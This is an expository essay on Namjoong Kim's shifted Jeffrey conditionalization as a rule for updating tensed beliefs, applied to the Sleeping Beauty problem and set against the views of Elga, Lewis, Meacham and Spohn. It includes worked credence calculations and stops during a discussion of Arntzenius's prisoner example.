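# Shifted Jeffrey conditionalization: Namjoong Kim's rule for updating beliefs about the time, and its answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem

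## The Sleeping Beauty problem and why ordinary updating fails

Bayesian epistemology is a theory of rational degrees of belief, called credences. A credence is a number between 0, for certainty that a claim is false, and 1, for certainty that it is true. A rational person's credences at any one time obey the laws of probability. Bayesians' standard rule for changing credences in response to evidence is conditionalization, which they designed for claims whose truth never changes, such as that lead has atomic number 82 or that a certain coin landed heads. "Today is Monday", however, is true for one day and then false for six, so anyone keeping track of the date has to stop believing it when Monday ends, even though the belief was correct on Monday.

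In *Sleeping Beauty and shifted Jeffrey conditionalization*, Namjoong Kim (2009) proposed a rule for updating beliefs about the time and applied it to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes without knowing what day it is. Kim concluded that on waking she should have a credence below 1/2 that a fair coin landed heads, and called this position the Lesser view.

### The experiment

Kim (2012) describes the problem this way in *Sleeping Beauty*. On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty, a perfectly rational agent, knows the whole procedure. That night experimenters will put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they will wake her on both Monday and Tuesday. Between those two wakings they will inject a drug that erases her memory of Monday, so her memories will stop at Sunday both times. One minute after each waking, they will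 tell her what day it is. The experiment ends on Wednesday, when they will tell her the day at once.

What is her credence in heads when she wakes on Monday? And what is it a minute later, when she hears that it is Monday?

Elga (2000) introduced the puzzle to philosophers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. He credits the name to Robert Stalnaker and the earliest examples of this kind of problem to unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. In Elga's version, nobody tells Beauty what day it is, although his argument depends on what she would think if she learned it. He also points out that the experimenters use the drug only after the Monday waking, so on Monday morning Beauty has forgotten nothing. She still can't tell which day it is, because a Tuesday waking would feel exactly the same.

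### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about the time

Beauty is uncertain about two kinds of proposition. "The coin lands heads" is an eternal proposition, whose truth value stays the same over time, while "Today is Monday" is a tensed proposition, whose truth value can change. Kim calls belief in an eternal proposition *de dicto* and belief in a tensed one *de nunc*. Belief *de se* is a wider class that includes claims whose truth can also vary from person to person, such as "I am pretty now".

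Kim rejected an anonymous referee's suggestion to eliminate tensed beliefs by replacing the word "today" with a date, arguing that this would make ordinary doubts irrational. Suppose it is Wednesday and someone who has lost track of the week gives a little credence to "today is not Wednesday". With the date filled in, the claim becomes "Wednesday is not Wednesday", which nobody should give any credence.

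David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes an insomniac who has been awake for hours and has lost track of the clock. He knows the date and knows that he will not sleep before morning. He may even know everything about what his world is like and still wonder what time it is. Representing his ignorance requires possibilities finer than possible worlds, such as centered worlds, each of which is a possible world together with a person and a time in it. The insomniac's credence is spread over many centered worlds that share a single possible world.

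Beauty's case looks like this. On Sunday she considers two kinds of world, heads and tails, and in each of them she knows that it is Sunday. When she wakes on Monday there are three possibilities:

- H1: the coin lands heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin lands tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin lands tails and it is Tuesday.

T1 and T2 belong to the same world and differ only in where Beauty is within it. (If the toss comes late, "lands" may of course refer to the future.)

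### Three answers

Elga is a "thirder", meaning he argues that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 when she wakes. His first step is to suppose that Beauty learns the coin landed tails. She would then know that she was in T1 or T2. The two feel the same from the inside, and the same eternal propositions are true in both, so even a very restricted principle of indifference gives them equal credence, and hence P(T1) = P(T2).

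He then compares H1 with T1. It should make no difference to Beauty whether the experimenters toss the coin before or after the Monday waking, since they need the result only to decide about Tuesday, so we can assume they toss it on Monday night. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because it is her credence that a fair coin will land heads on a future toss. Hence P(H1) = P(T1). All three credences are therefore equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/3.

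Elga mentions a quicker argument for the same number but does not rely on it. In a thousand runs of the experiment, the coin lands heads about 500 times, giving about 500 wakings, and tails about 500 times, giving about 1,000. About a third of all wakings therefore occur in runs where the coin lands heads.

Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2, and those who agree with him are "halfers". As Kim reconstructs the argument, Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, only new and relevant evidence can change a credence, and waking gives her no new evidence about what the world is like, because she knew all along that she would wake. So she stays at 1/2 and divides the other half equally between T1 and T2, with 1/4 for each. When the experimenters tell her that it is Monday, T2 drops out and she rescales what is left:

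(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

The second number is awkward because, if the toss takes place on Monday night, Beauty is now two-thirds confident that an untossed fair coin will land heads.

Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping beauty and the dynamics of de se beliefs*, avoids it by answering 1/2 both times, which makes him a "double halfer". On his account, Beauty first distributes her credence over possible worlds, then divides each world's share among its centers. Waking adds a second center to the tails world, and hearing that it is Monday removes it. Neither event rules out a world, so neither changes her credence in heads. If she regards the two tails centers as equally likely, the three views give the following results.

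| View | H1 on waking | T1 on waking | T2 on waking | Heads after hearing "Monday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If Beauty wakes on Tuesday, the coin landed tails, so her waking credence in heads equals her credence in heads given Monday multiplied by her credence that it is Monday. If she gives any credence to its being Tuesday, this product is smaller than her credence in heads given Monday, so the two credences in heads cannot both be 1/2. Elga holds that her credence in heads should be 1/2 once she knows it is Monday, and so accepts that it changes on waking. Lewis instead keeps it at 1/2 on waking and accepts that it rises to 2/3 when she learns it is Monday. Meacham can keep it at 1/2 both times because he rejects an assumption Elga and Lewis share, that on learning it is Monday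 Beauty should adopt the credence she already had in heads given Monday. On his view, that conditional credence is 2/3 when she wakes, but her credence in heads is 1/2 after she learns it is Monday.

So the quarrel over the coin is in part a quarrel over how to update.

### Strict and Jeffrey conditionalization

Strict conditionalization covers the case in which a person becomes certain of some evidence E. Her new credence in any claim A is her old credence in A given E:

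C_new(A) = C_old(A | E) = C_old(A and E) / C_old(E)

The formula makes sense only if C_old(E) is above 0.

Often experience does not deliver certainty. Richard Jeffrey generalized the rule in 1965 for such cases. Take a partition, that is, a list of claims E₁, …, Eₙ of which exactly one is true, and suppose that an experience directly changes a person's credences in these and nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* gives the rule as a weighted average in which the conditional credences stay fixed and only the weights change:

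C_new(A) = C_old(A | E₁) × C_new(E₁) + … + C_old(A | Eₙ) × C_new(Eₙ)

For example, a woman knows that someone has left a glove in her unlit hallway, and she thinks it equally likely to be black or brown. Her credence that it is her brother's is 0.8 if it is black and 0.2 if it is brown, so her overall credence that it is his is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. She peers at it, and her credence that it is black rises to 0.7. The glance doesn't affect how likely a glove of either color is to be her brother's, so she keeps 0.8 and 0.2 and changes only the weights. Her new credence that it is his is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If she then turns on the light and sees that the glove is black, the weights become 1 and 0 and her credence rises to 0.8, as in strict conditionalization.

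### Why neither rule gets Beauty from Sunday to Monday

On Sunday night Beauty is certain that it is Sunday, so C_old(Monday) = 0. Let E be anything she might learn that she already gives some credence. Her credence in "it is Monday and E" cannot be greater than her credence in "it is Monday", so it is also 0, and C_old(Monday | E) = 0 / C_old(E) = 0. Conditionalizing on E therefore leaves her certain that it is Sunday. She can't conditionalize on "it is Monday" itself, because the formula then gives 0/0, which is undefined.

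Meacham makes the same point with a clock. Conditionalizing means eliminating the possibilities that conflict with the evidence and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. A person who does this can lose possibilities but never gain any, so her certainties are permanent. Suppose she watches a clock she knows to be accurate. At 9:00 she is certain that it is 9:00, and if she updates by conditionalization, she must still be certain of it when the clock reads 9:01. Permanent certainty is an acceptable idealization for eternal propositions, such as those about lead or a past coin toss, because a true one never becomes false. But it is plainly wrong for tensed propositions, which can be true at one time and false at another.

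Jeffrey's rule also fails here. Suppose Beauty uses the partition Sunday, Monday, Tuesday, and waking moves all her credence from Sunday to the other two days. To find her new credence in heads she needs C_old(heads | Monday), which on Sunday is again 0/0. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restricts the rule to partitions in which every member had a nonzero credence just before the change. Heads and tails form a partition that meets this condition. But on Sunday her credence in Monday was 0 given heads and 0 given tails. The rule takes a weighted average of these, so her new credence in Monday is still 0, whatever her new credences in heads and tails. Another of the encyclopedia's entries, *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), concludes that Jeffrey's rule "fails just as badly" as conditionalization here and credits Kim's 2009 paper with showing it.

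The zeros are only part of the problem. Suppose someone knows on Monday that a storm is either fast or slow. If it is fast, the probability of rain is 0.9 on Monday and 0.2 on Tuesday, so on Monday her credence in "it rains today" given a fast storm is 0.9. She sleeps, wakes on Tuesday, and has not yet looked outside. The same conditional credence should now be 0.2, but Jeffrey's rule, applied to fast and slow, keeps it at 0.9. She was never certain about the storm or the rain. The rule fails because it holds fixed a conditional credence that should change when "today" refers to a different day. She could put "it rains today" into the partition directly, but then she would have to supply its new credence herself instead of getting it from the rule.

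In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis asks what happens to decision theory if all attitudes are *de se*, and answers "very little". We replace worlds with centered worlds, and "All else is just as before." This now notorious remark is right about a person's credences at a single moment, because probabilities and the values she places on outcomes attach to centered worlds as easily as to worlds. But it is wrong about how credences change over time, for the reasons just given. Elga, who quotes the answer as "Not much", concluded from Sleeping Beauty that at least one new question arises about how a rational person should update.

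It is less clear whether Lewis ever meant to endorse conditionalization for tensed beliefs. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Lewis on updating and self-location*, thinks there is little evidence that he did. The remark is about decision theory, which need not include an updating rule, and a footnote Lewis published in 1996 shows that he saw the difficulty by then. In the footnote, he describes turning out the light just before midnight and lying awake for hours, as his credence shifts from the belief that it is before midnight to the belief that it is after. He finds it far from obvious that this change follows Jeffrey's rule, "let alone" conditionalization.

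In the Sleeping Beauty problem, ordinary updating fails at the step from Sunday night to waking, where neither strict nor Jeffrey conditionalization works. Strict conditionalization can be applied between waking and hearing what day it is, because Beauty gives both Monday and Tuesday some credence and the day does not change in that time. Elga and Lewis both apply it there, but they disagree about the earlier step. Elga reaches the waking credence by reasoning backwards from what Beauty would think if she knew the day. Lewis carries Sunday's 1/2 forward on the ground that she has learned nothing relevant. As Meacham notes, neither states an explicit account of how beliefs about one's own place and time should change, so neither has a general rule for getting from Beauty's Sunday credences to her waking credences.

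## How shifted Jeffrey conditionalization works

On Sunday Beauty gives no credence to "it is Monday", but she has opinions about what will happen tomorrow, which Kim's rule uses. "I will wake tomorrow", thought on Sunday, and "I wake today", thought on Monday, concern the same event. So if Beauty knows that one day has passed, she can adopt her Sunday credence in the first as her credence in the second. Re-expressing a claim from another time like this is called a shift. If she doesn't know how many days have passed, she makes the shift for each number of days she thinks possible and takes a weighted average of the results, much as in Jeffrey's rule.

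The formula below is a reconstruction of the rule in *Sleeping Beauty and shifted Jeffrey conditionalization*, and Kim's own notation may differ. Let A be any claim and E all of the person's present evidence. Then C_new(A) is the sum, over every possible number of days i, of

C_old(A will hold i days on | E will hold i days on) × C_new(i days have passed)

The weights on the right are her credences, after taking E into account, about how much time has passed. If she is certain that no time has passed, the formula reduces to strict conditionalization. If she is certain that exactly one day has passed, the only remaining term is her old credence that A would hold tomorrow given that E would. Schwarz, in *Mike Titelbaum on Shifting and Sleeping Beauty*, suggests a one-term rule like this, except that he shifts to the next point at which new information arrives instead of counting days.

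### A case without memory loss

Suppose a woman goes to bed with a fever on Monday evening and wakes in daylight, unsure whether she has slept through one night or two. She has not forgotten anything, and she sees through the window that the sky is overcast. How confident should she be that it will rain today?

She first lists the possible elapsed times, one day and two days. For each, she shifts both the claim and the evidence back to Monday. If one day has passed, "it rains today" becomes Monday's "it rains tomorrow", and "the sky is overcast" becomes Monday's "the sky will be overcast tomorrow". If two days have passed, both become claims about the day after tomorrow. She had read the forecast on Monday, so she already had credences about both days, and for each day she takes her Monday credence in rain given an overcast sky. Finally, she weights these two credences by how likely she now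 thinks each elapsed time is.

| Days passed | Monday's credence in rain on that day, given an overcast sky | Present credence that this many days have passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Her new credence in rain is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

The zero credences that made the ordinary rules fail cause no problem here, because the formula conditions on an overcast sky tomorrow, which she thought possible on Monday, and not on "it is Tuesday". The shift also handles the fast and slow storms. Given a fast storm, her credence on Tuesday in "it rains today" comes from her credence on Monday in "it rains tomorrow", which was 0.2. The 0.9 applies only to rain on Monday.

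### Beauty's credence in heads

When Beauty wakes, her evidence is that she is waking today with memories that stop at Sunday. This can happen only on Monday or Tuesday, so either one or two days have passed since Sunday. "The coin lands heads" is an eternal proposition, so shifting it changes nothing, and only the evidence has to be shifted.

- **One day.** On Sunday she was certain that she would wake on Monday with such memories, however the coin landed. Her credence in heads given that she would do so was therefore just her credence in heads, 1/2.
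- **Two days.** She would wake on Tuesday with such memories only if the coin landed tails. Her credence in heads given that was 0.

Her new credence in heads is then

1/2 × C_new(Monday) + 0 × C_new(Tuesday) = half her credence that it is Monday.

The same calculation gives T1 (tails and Monday) the other half of her credence in Monday and T2 (tails and Tuesday) all of her credence in Tuesday.

| Credence in Monday | H1 (heads and Monday) | T1 | T2 |
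|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 8/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The last row also gives her credences a minute later, once she has heard that it is Monday. She can calculate them from her Sunday credences, by giving all the weight to Monday, or from her waking credences, by setting T2 to zero and rescaling the rest. Since H1 and T1 are always equal, both methods give heads a credence of 1/2, whatever credence she gave to Monday when she woke.

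This is the Lesser view, on which Beauty's credence in heads is below 1/2 as long as she gives Tuesday any credence. For it to be 1/3, she has to give Monday a credence of 2/3. The rule doesn't require this, because it takes her credences about the elapsed time as an input. Elga's principle of indifference gives the 2/3 by setting T2 equal to T1. Since T1 has half of Monday's credence, Tuesday then gets half as much credence as Monday.

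Kim is "not sympathetic" to the additional assumption that takes Elga from "less than 1/2" to 1/3, but does not argue the point further there. Someone who rejects indifference can accept the row with 8/9, where Beauty thinks a Monday waking is four times as likely as a Tuesday waking if the coin landed tails. However, the Lesser view constrains Beauty's credence in heads only weakly. It allows a credence close to 0 if she is nearly sure that it is Tuesday, though it does rule out both the halfer and double-halfer positions.

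Beauty's beliefs change at several other points in the experiment. In a dissertation, *Sleeping Beauty and De Nunc Updating* (2010), Kim tested the rule on various of these changes and revised it in light of the results. A Tuesday waking illustrates the kind of difficulty such a test can reveal. Beauty's most recent credences before it are from late Monday, when she knew what day it was. If we use those as C_old, with one day elapsed, she should be certain of tails, since only after tails would she wake the next day with memories that stop at Sunday. But the drug has erased Monday, so she can't consult those credences. The calculation has to start from Sunday, so a fully general rule must specify which earlier credences count as the old ones.

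Kim calls the revised rule General Shifted Jeffrey Conditionalization and "suspect[s]" that it is the general rule for updating credences in tensed propositions.

### The earlier self as an expert

Why should anyone follow such a rule? Kim's defence appeals to a principle of deference from Haim Gaifman's work on higher-order probability, which concerns credences about credences. To treat someone as an expert about A is to have credences that satisfy

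C(A | the expert's credence in A is x) = x.

If I regard a forecaster as an expert on rain and learn only that her credence in rain is 0.7, mine should be 0.7 too. Spohn (2023) explains that Gaifman's definition gives a more general reading of the reflection principle, which tells a person to defer to her own future credences. To defend an updating rule, we can instead treat the earlier self as the expert.

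Beauty has good reason to trust her Sunday credences. She knew the set-up and what day it was then, and by Monday morning she has forgotten nothing. On Sunday she lacked only the evidence of waking, so she should later adopt the credences she had on Sunday conditional on that evidence, rather than her unconditional Sunday credences.

An expert's tensed beliefs are about the expert's own time, which complicates deferring to the expert. Schwarz (2017), in *Experts with self-locating beliefs*, illustrates this with two people on a long path, in contact by phone. If the one ahead reports "there are strawberries here", and the one behind knows that she is 2 km ahead, he should expect strawberries 2 km down the path, not at his own feet. When he wants her opinion in light of something he sees where he is, he has to make the opposite adjustment and consider her credence given that it is true 2 km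 behind her.

If he is unsure how far ahead she is, he makes both adjustments for each possible distance and averages the results, weighted by his credences in the distances. Schwarz's sum has the form of Kim's rule if days replace kilometres and the earlier self replaces the friend. On the path, the friend may also be unsure how far apart they are, so he must use her credence given each distance. That step is unnecessary for Beauty on Sunday, because she can hardly doubt that two days from now two days will have passed.

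The argument for the rule then takes two steps. The laws of probability alone guarantee that C_new(A) is the sum, over the possible elapsed times, of

C_new(A | i days have passed) × C_new(i days have passed).

Deference to the earlier self then supplies the conditional credences:

C_new(A | i days have passed) = C_old(A will hold i days on | E will hold i days on).

Substituting the second line into the first gives the rule.

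### The premise that Lewis denies

Nobody in the debate disputes the first step, so the argument depends on the second, which we can call the carry-over premise. Under this premise, the later self keeps the earlier self's credences conditional on the elapsed time after the shift. This implies that when Beauty wakes, her credence in heads given that it is Monday must be 1/2, because on Sunday her credence in heads given that she would wake the next day was 1/2.

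Ordinary conditionalization needs a premise of the same kind. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, shows that conditioning on E is right exactly when the person now fully believes E and the relevance of E to every other claim is the same after the update as before. Coherence at each moment does not guarantee the second condition, called rigidity, and Jeffrey's own rule relies on it too. Leitgeb and Pettigrew, who derive rules for credences from the aim of accuracy, found that Jeffrey conditionalization violates their accuracy norm unless one assumes rigidity. Kim's rule is therefore not unusual in needing a premise about what stays fixed, but this does mean that a critic can reject the premise without making any mistake in probability.

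Lewis in effect rejects the premise that Beauty's credence in heads given Monday is 1/2, because his view puts it at 2/3. He gives Monday a credence of 3/4, and with that weight Kim's rule would put her credence in heads at 3/8 on waking. Kim holds the conditional credence fixed and lets the waking credence in heads fall, while Lewis keeps the waking credence at 1/2 and lets the conditional credence rise.

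The credence of 2/3 looks odd if the experimenters have yet to toss the coin, and this oddity is the best intuitive support for Kim's side. I don't think it is decisive, since Lewis saw the consequence and accepted it. Accepting shifting doesn't settle the matter either, because Schwarz also updates by shifting but thinks 1/2 is the most plausible answer if there are genuine norms linking a person's credences at different times.

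### Spohn's rule of time shift

Kim's formula takes the credences about elapsed time as given. Spohn (2017), in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, gives a rule with the same structure that also shows how evidence affects those credences. He separates belief change caused by evidence from belief change caused by the passage of time, as a person's inner sense of time registers it.

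A person first updates her credences for the passage of time. Suppose she was unsure whether it was June 6 or June 7, and is now unsure whether one or two days have passed since. It may now be June 7, 8 or 9, and there are two ways for it to be June 8. If she was evenly divided on both questions and the two uncertainties are independent, her credences in those dates are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Spohn says he has little to offer in support of independence, except that he can't see how one uncertainty could depend on the other. Her credences in other claims follow by a shifted version of Jeffrey's rule, and her credences in eternal propositions stay the same. She conditionalizes on her evidence only after this step.

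Both versions give the feverish woman the same credence in rain, but Spohn's derives the equal weights that the earlier calculation assumed. Suppose that before looking out of the window she gave 2/3 to having slept one night and 1/3 to having slept two, and that on Monday her credence in an overcast sky was 0.4 for Tuesday and 0.8 for Wednesday. She considered an overcast sky twice as likely on Wednesday, so seeing one makes her credence in each possibility 1/2. These are the weights in the first table, and her credence in rain is again 0.625.

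Spohn puts the shift first because what we see and hear corrects our sense of time, and a later shift would bring back the uncertainty that the evidence had just removed. He admits that separating the steps is artificial, because in ordinary life they happen together.

He illustrates the procedure with a story by Frank Arntzenius about a prisoner. At 6 p.m. a guard locks him in an empty cell. A fair coin decides whether he will go free the next day or stay for three years. If he is to stay, the light in the cell will go off just before midnight, and otherwise it will burn all night. At 11 p.m. the light is on, as it would be in either case. But the prisoner has no clock, and his sense of time gives him a credence of only 2/3 that midnight has not yet come. His credence that the light would be on now is therefore 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Seeing that it is on raises his credence that it is still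 before midnight to 4/5, and his credence that he will go free becomes

1/2 × 4/5 + 1 × 1/5 = 3/5.

If he had known that it was 11 p.m., the light would have given him no evidence about the coin, and his credence would have stayed at 1/2. His credence in an eternal proposition changed because he was unsure of the time, even though he had taken no drug and lost no memories.

Spohn treats Beauty in the same way. He considers her credences just before she wakes, when she has lost track of the day, and argues that she should divide them equally between Monday and Tuesday because the story gives her no hint about which day it is. Heads and tails still have 1/2 each, so each of four possibilities gets 1/4: heads and Monday, heads and Tuesday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. Her credence in "I am awake now" is 3/4, because she would sleep through Tuesday if the coin landed heads. Waking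 rules out heads and Tuesday and leaves the other three possibilities with 1/3 each, so her credence is now 2/3 in Monday and 1/3 in heads.

The answer is exactly 1/3 only if Beauty divides her credence equally between Monday and Tuesday before waking. If she felt that little time had passed and gave Monday 4/5, she would end with 8/9 for Monday and 4/9 for heads, as in the third row of Beauty's table. Spohn would call that a different story, since the usual one leaves no room for such hunches. But his 1/3 still depends on a symmetry assumption that Kim's "less than 1/2" does not require.

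Spohn also has a reply to Lewis. Darren Bradley, on Lewis's behalf, had objected to Elga's appeal to the chance of a fair coin. He argued that since learning it was Tuesday would give Beauty evidence about the toss that overrides the chance, learning it is Monday must do so too. In response, Spohn stops relying on chances. His argument would work just as well if the second waking depended on some event for which Beauty had only a personal credence. If that credence started at 0.8 instead of 1/2, it would be 2/3 when she woke.

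Instead of chances, he uses the order in which Beauty might learn things. Suppose that just before waking she learned that it was Monday. Apart from the date, her beliefs would be the same as on Sunday, so her credence in heads would be 1/2. She was always certain of being awake on Monday, so learning next that she is awake would change nothing. Conditionalization gives the same result in either order, so her credence in heads must also be 1/2 if she wakes first and then learns that it is Monday.

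This argument is good if one accepts its starting state. But that state assumes that, before Beauty wakes, the day is independent of how the coin landed, and Spohn gets this independence by carrying her Sunday credences forward. He relies on the same carry-over premise, but supports it with a rule about the passage of time instead of deference to an expert.

A halfer can also ask whether Beauty has credences while she is asleep. Spohn answers that we keep our beliefs when we sleep, and cites Karlander and Spectre's version of the story, in which a bell rings in place of each waking. In that version, Beauty clearly has credences just before she hears the bell, and she must allow for the possibility that it is Tuesday, the coin landed heads, and no bell will ring. In the original story, she sleeps through Tuesday if the coin landed heads and can never find herself in that situation, so a halfer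 could accept a credence of 1/3 in heads on hearing the bell but still insist on 1/2 on waking.

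## Can credence in heads change without new evidence about the world?

Lewis kept Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 because she learns nothing new about the world when she wakes. Under Kim's 2009 rule, her credence falls below 1/2, but deriving that result does not explain where the reasoning of halfers like Lewis goes wrong. Kim took up that question in 2012.

Some thirders answer that Beauty does have new evidence. Weintraub argued in 2004 that she learns it is Monday or Tuesday, which she did not believe on Sunday. Kim agrees that this is news about the time, but thinks Weintraub fails to explain why it should be news about the coin. Kim therefore grants the halfers' premise and attacks the principle they use to get from it to 1/2. Under this principle, which Kim calls Preservation, a person's credence in a hypothesis should not change if her evidence contains nothing new about the hypothesis's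 topic. In Beauty's case the topic is what the world is like, as opposed to what time it is.

### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

Kim gives a counterexample from physics. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the sun shifts more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein presented general relativity in 1915, and when physicists saw that it accounted for the shift, they became more confident in the theory. But they had learned nothing new about Mercury, and conditionalizing on a claim that already has credence 1 changes no credences. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

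Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, proposed that the physicists learned that the theory, together with their background knowledge, entails the shift. But standard Bayesianism requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including truths about what entails what, so ideal physicists would already have been certain of this. Garber therefore works with a limited language in which "the theory entails the shift" is a sentence with no internal structure, so that a rational person can be unsure of it. To preserve some of the sentence's meaning, he adds the condition that anyone certain of X and of "X entails Y" must also be certain of Y.

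Kim illustrates the model with numbers, which reduce to these four:

| | The theory entails the shift | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The theory is false | 0.2 | 0.4 |

At first the physicists' credence in the theory is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When they learn that the theory entails the shift, they rule out the right-hand column, and their credence becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. Other numbers would have produced a smaller rise or even a fall, so the example shows only that a discovery about entailment can change credence in a physical theory.

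Kim considers Garber's solution more or less standard, but Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that approaches of this type cannot solve the problem. The counterexample to Preservation could survive that criticism, because it requires only that the physicists were right to become more confident, whatever the best model of their reasoning. But Kim's account of Beauty depends on the Garber-style model itself.

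### What Beauty learns on waking

Beauty is by stipulation a perfect reasoner, so she can't discover a logical truth. Kim therefore uses a claim about entailment that is not a logical truth. The idea comes from Jeffrey's remark that Newton might have known that his theory implied the true account of the tides without knowing which account was true. Whether the theory implies "the true account" depends on how the tides actually work as well as on logic.

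In Beauty's case, the corresponding phrase is "the true claim about the day", which refers to either "it is Monday" or "it is Tuesday". Kim argues as follows.

1. Beauty wakes with memories that stop at Sunday. From this and her knowledge of the experiment, she infers that it is Monday or Tuesday.
2. If it is Monday, her waking, her background knowledge and the true claim about the day together entail neither heads nor tails.
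3. If it is Tuesday, they entail tails.
4. For her, then, "it is Monday or Tuesday" is equivalent to "my waking, taken with the true claim about the day, either settles nothing about the coin or entails tails".
5. This second claim was false on Sunday, when it was neither Monday nor Tuesday, so she learns it only on waking.

Beauty thus has new evidence about how her waking bears on the coin, even though she has no new evidence about what the world is like. Preservation fails for physicists who get such evidence, so Kim concludes that Lewis can't rely on that principle. Kim also proposes a more careful principle, under which a person's credence about a topic stays the same if she has learned nothing new about the topic and nothing new about what different pieces of evidence imply about it. Lewis can't use this principle either, because Beauty doesn't meet the second condition.

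A halfer might instead argue that Beauty should keep her credence in heads at 1/2 because she knows the coin is fair. In a footnote, Kim allows that this argument could independently support Lewis, but does not pursue it because philosophers disagree about when evidence overrides a known chance.

### The same trouble for Elga

Kim admits that this criticism also affects the thirders. Elga's argument requires Beauty's credence in heads given Monday to be 1/2. One natural defence of this value uses a conditional version of Preservation. Beauty was certain on Sunday that she would wake on Monday, so supposing that she is now awake on Monday adds no information about the world, and she should keep her Sunday credence under that supposition. But this principle has the same exception as the original. Elga cannot turn to a more careful version either, because Beauty did not believe on Sunday that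 "my waking settles nothing about the coin".

Neither side's argument succeeds when defended in this way. Kim counts this as progress because "it is better to have no answer than to have a contradictory one". This conclusion does not cover Elga's own defence, which relies on the chance of a toss that has yet to take place. But the admission matters for shifted Jeffrey conditionalization, because the carry-over premise, which lets Beauty keep her Sunday credences conditional on the elapsed time, yields the same 1/2.

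Kim then suggests a repair. Suppose Beauty hypothetically adds to her beliefs that her waking settles nothing about the coin. This is purely negative information, and she was neutral between heads and tails before, so it gives her no reason to favor either, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. If she instead supposes that her waking entails tails, her credence in heads should be 0. She gives each possibility some credence, so her actual credence in heads must lie between 0 and 1/2.

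The weak point is the claim that negative information can't change the credence of someone who was neutral. If a search of a suspect's house could turn up proof of guilt but never proof of innocence, then finding nothing counts slightly in the suspect's favor. Similarly, Beauty's waking, taken with the day, might entail tails but could never entail heads. If she learns that it entails neither, she can rule out a tails possibility. Her credence in heads then rises from 1/3 to 1/2 on Elga's figures, and from 1/2 to 2/3 on Lewis's. Kim gets 1/2 by starting from her credence on Sunday, when she was neutral, whereas Lewis starts from her credence on waking, when he thinks she is still neutral. The repair therefore depends on the carry-over premise and can't independently support it.

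### Does the equivalence do the work?

Kim uses footnotes to answer several objections from the journal's referees. One referee denied that anyone can receive evidence about logic. Kim replied that he learned much of what he knows about logic by looking at textbooks.

Another referee argued that if "it is Monday or Tuesday" is old evidence, then so is anything equivalent to it, and neither can change Beauty's credence. Kim replies that the equivalent claim is old only with respect to what the world is like, and is new with respect to what her waking implies. This answers the objection as the referee put it, but a harder version remains. If the two claims are equivalent for Beauty, she has learned one thing under two descriptions, and it is unclear why the second description should justify a change in credence that the first does not.

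Almost any news about the date can be redescribed in a similar way. Suppose Beauty takes no drug, always knows what day it is, and will hear the result of the toss on Tuesday evening. On Monday morning she can say that her being awake, together with the true claim about the day, settles nothing about the coin. By Kim's standard, this is new evidence about implication, because the same words expressed something false on Sunday. Yet her credence in heads should obviously stay at 1/2. Kim can reply that such evidence permits a change without requiring one. But then people who simply keep track of the date may also change their credence, and something else has to explain why Beauty should do so when they should not.

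A third referee objected that Garber's model doesn't apply, because it requires sentences without internal structure and Kim's have a lot of structure. Kim replied that Garber used unstructured sentences only to let people learn logical truths. Beauty's new claim was false on Sunday, so she could not have known it then. That explains how she can learn it, but it also means she can't calculate her new credence as the physicists did. They could conditionalize on the entailment because they gave it a credence of 0.5 before they discovered it. Beauty gave her new claim a credence of 0 on Sunday, so conditionalizing on it from there gives 0/0, as it did with "it is Monday".

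Kim tries to narrow the gap between the physicists' case and Beauty's with a story about dinner. Beth, a professor of logic, is wondering whether her host, John, will serve chardonnay or pinot noir. She knows that steak is her favorite dish, that chardonnay doesn't go with steak, that John always matches the wine to the food, and that if he had only one girlfriend, he would cook her favorite dish. He asks Beth to be his girlfriend, and she agrees. If she is his only girlfriend, he will cook steak and serve pinot noir, but if she is one of several, her love of steak doesn't settle which wine he will serve. On Kim's numbers, her credence in chardonnay falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

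The example's structure is very close to Beauty's, but its numbers come from four equally likely cases, and the wine is chardonnay in the only case where Beth is not John's girlfriend. Her becoming his girlfriend is therefore ordinary evidence against chardonnay, and Kim concedes that conditionalizing on that fact alone explains the drop. Beauty has no such fact to conditionalize on, which was the halfers' original objection.

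Kim has therefore shown that Preservation has exceptions, so Lewis cannot treat it as a law. Whether Beauty's case is one of them still depends on the rule for tensed beliefs and its carry-over premise, because the equivalence does not show that it is.

### A prisoner with his memory intact

Arntzenius's prisoner, who forgets nothing, looks like a better exception. By Spohn's figures, seeing the light still on at 11 p.m. raises his credence in release from 1/2 to 3/5. If he first considers the light at 1 a.m., his credence rises to 36/41, or about 0.88. Yet at 6 p.m. he was already certain that the light would be on at 11, whichever way the coin landed, so at 11 he seems to learn nothing new about the world.

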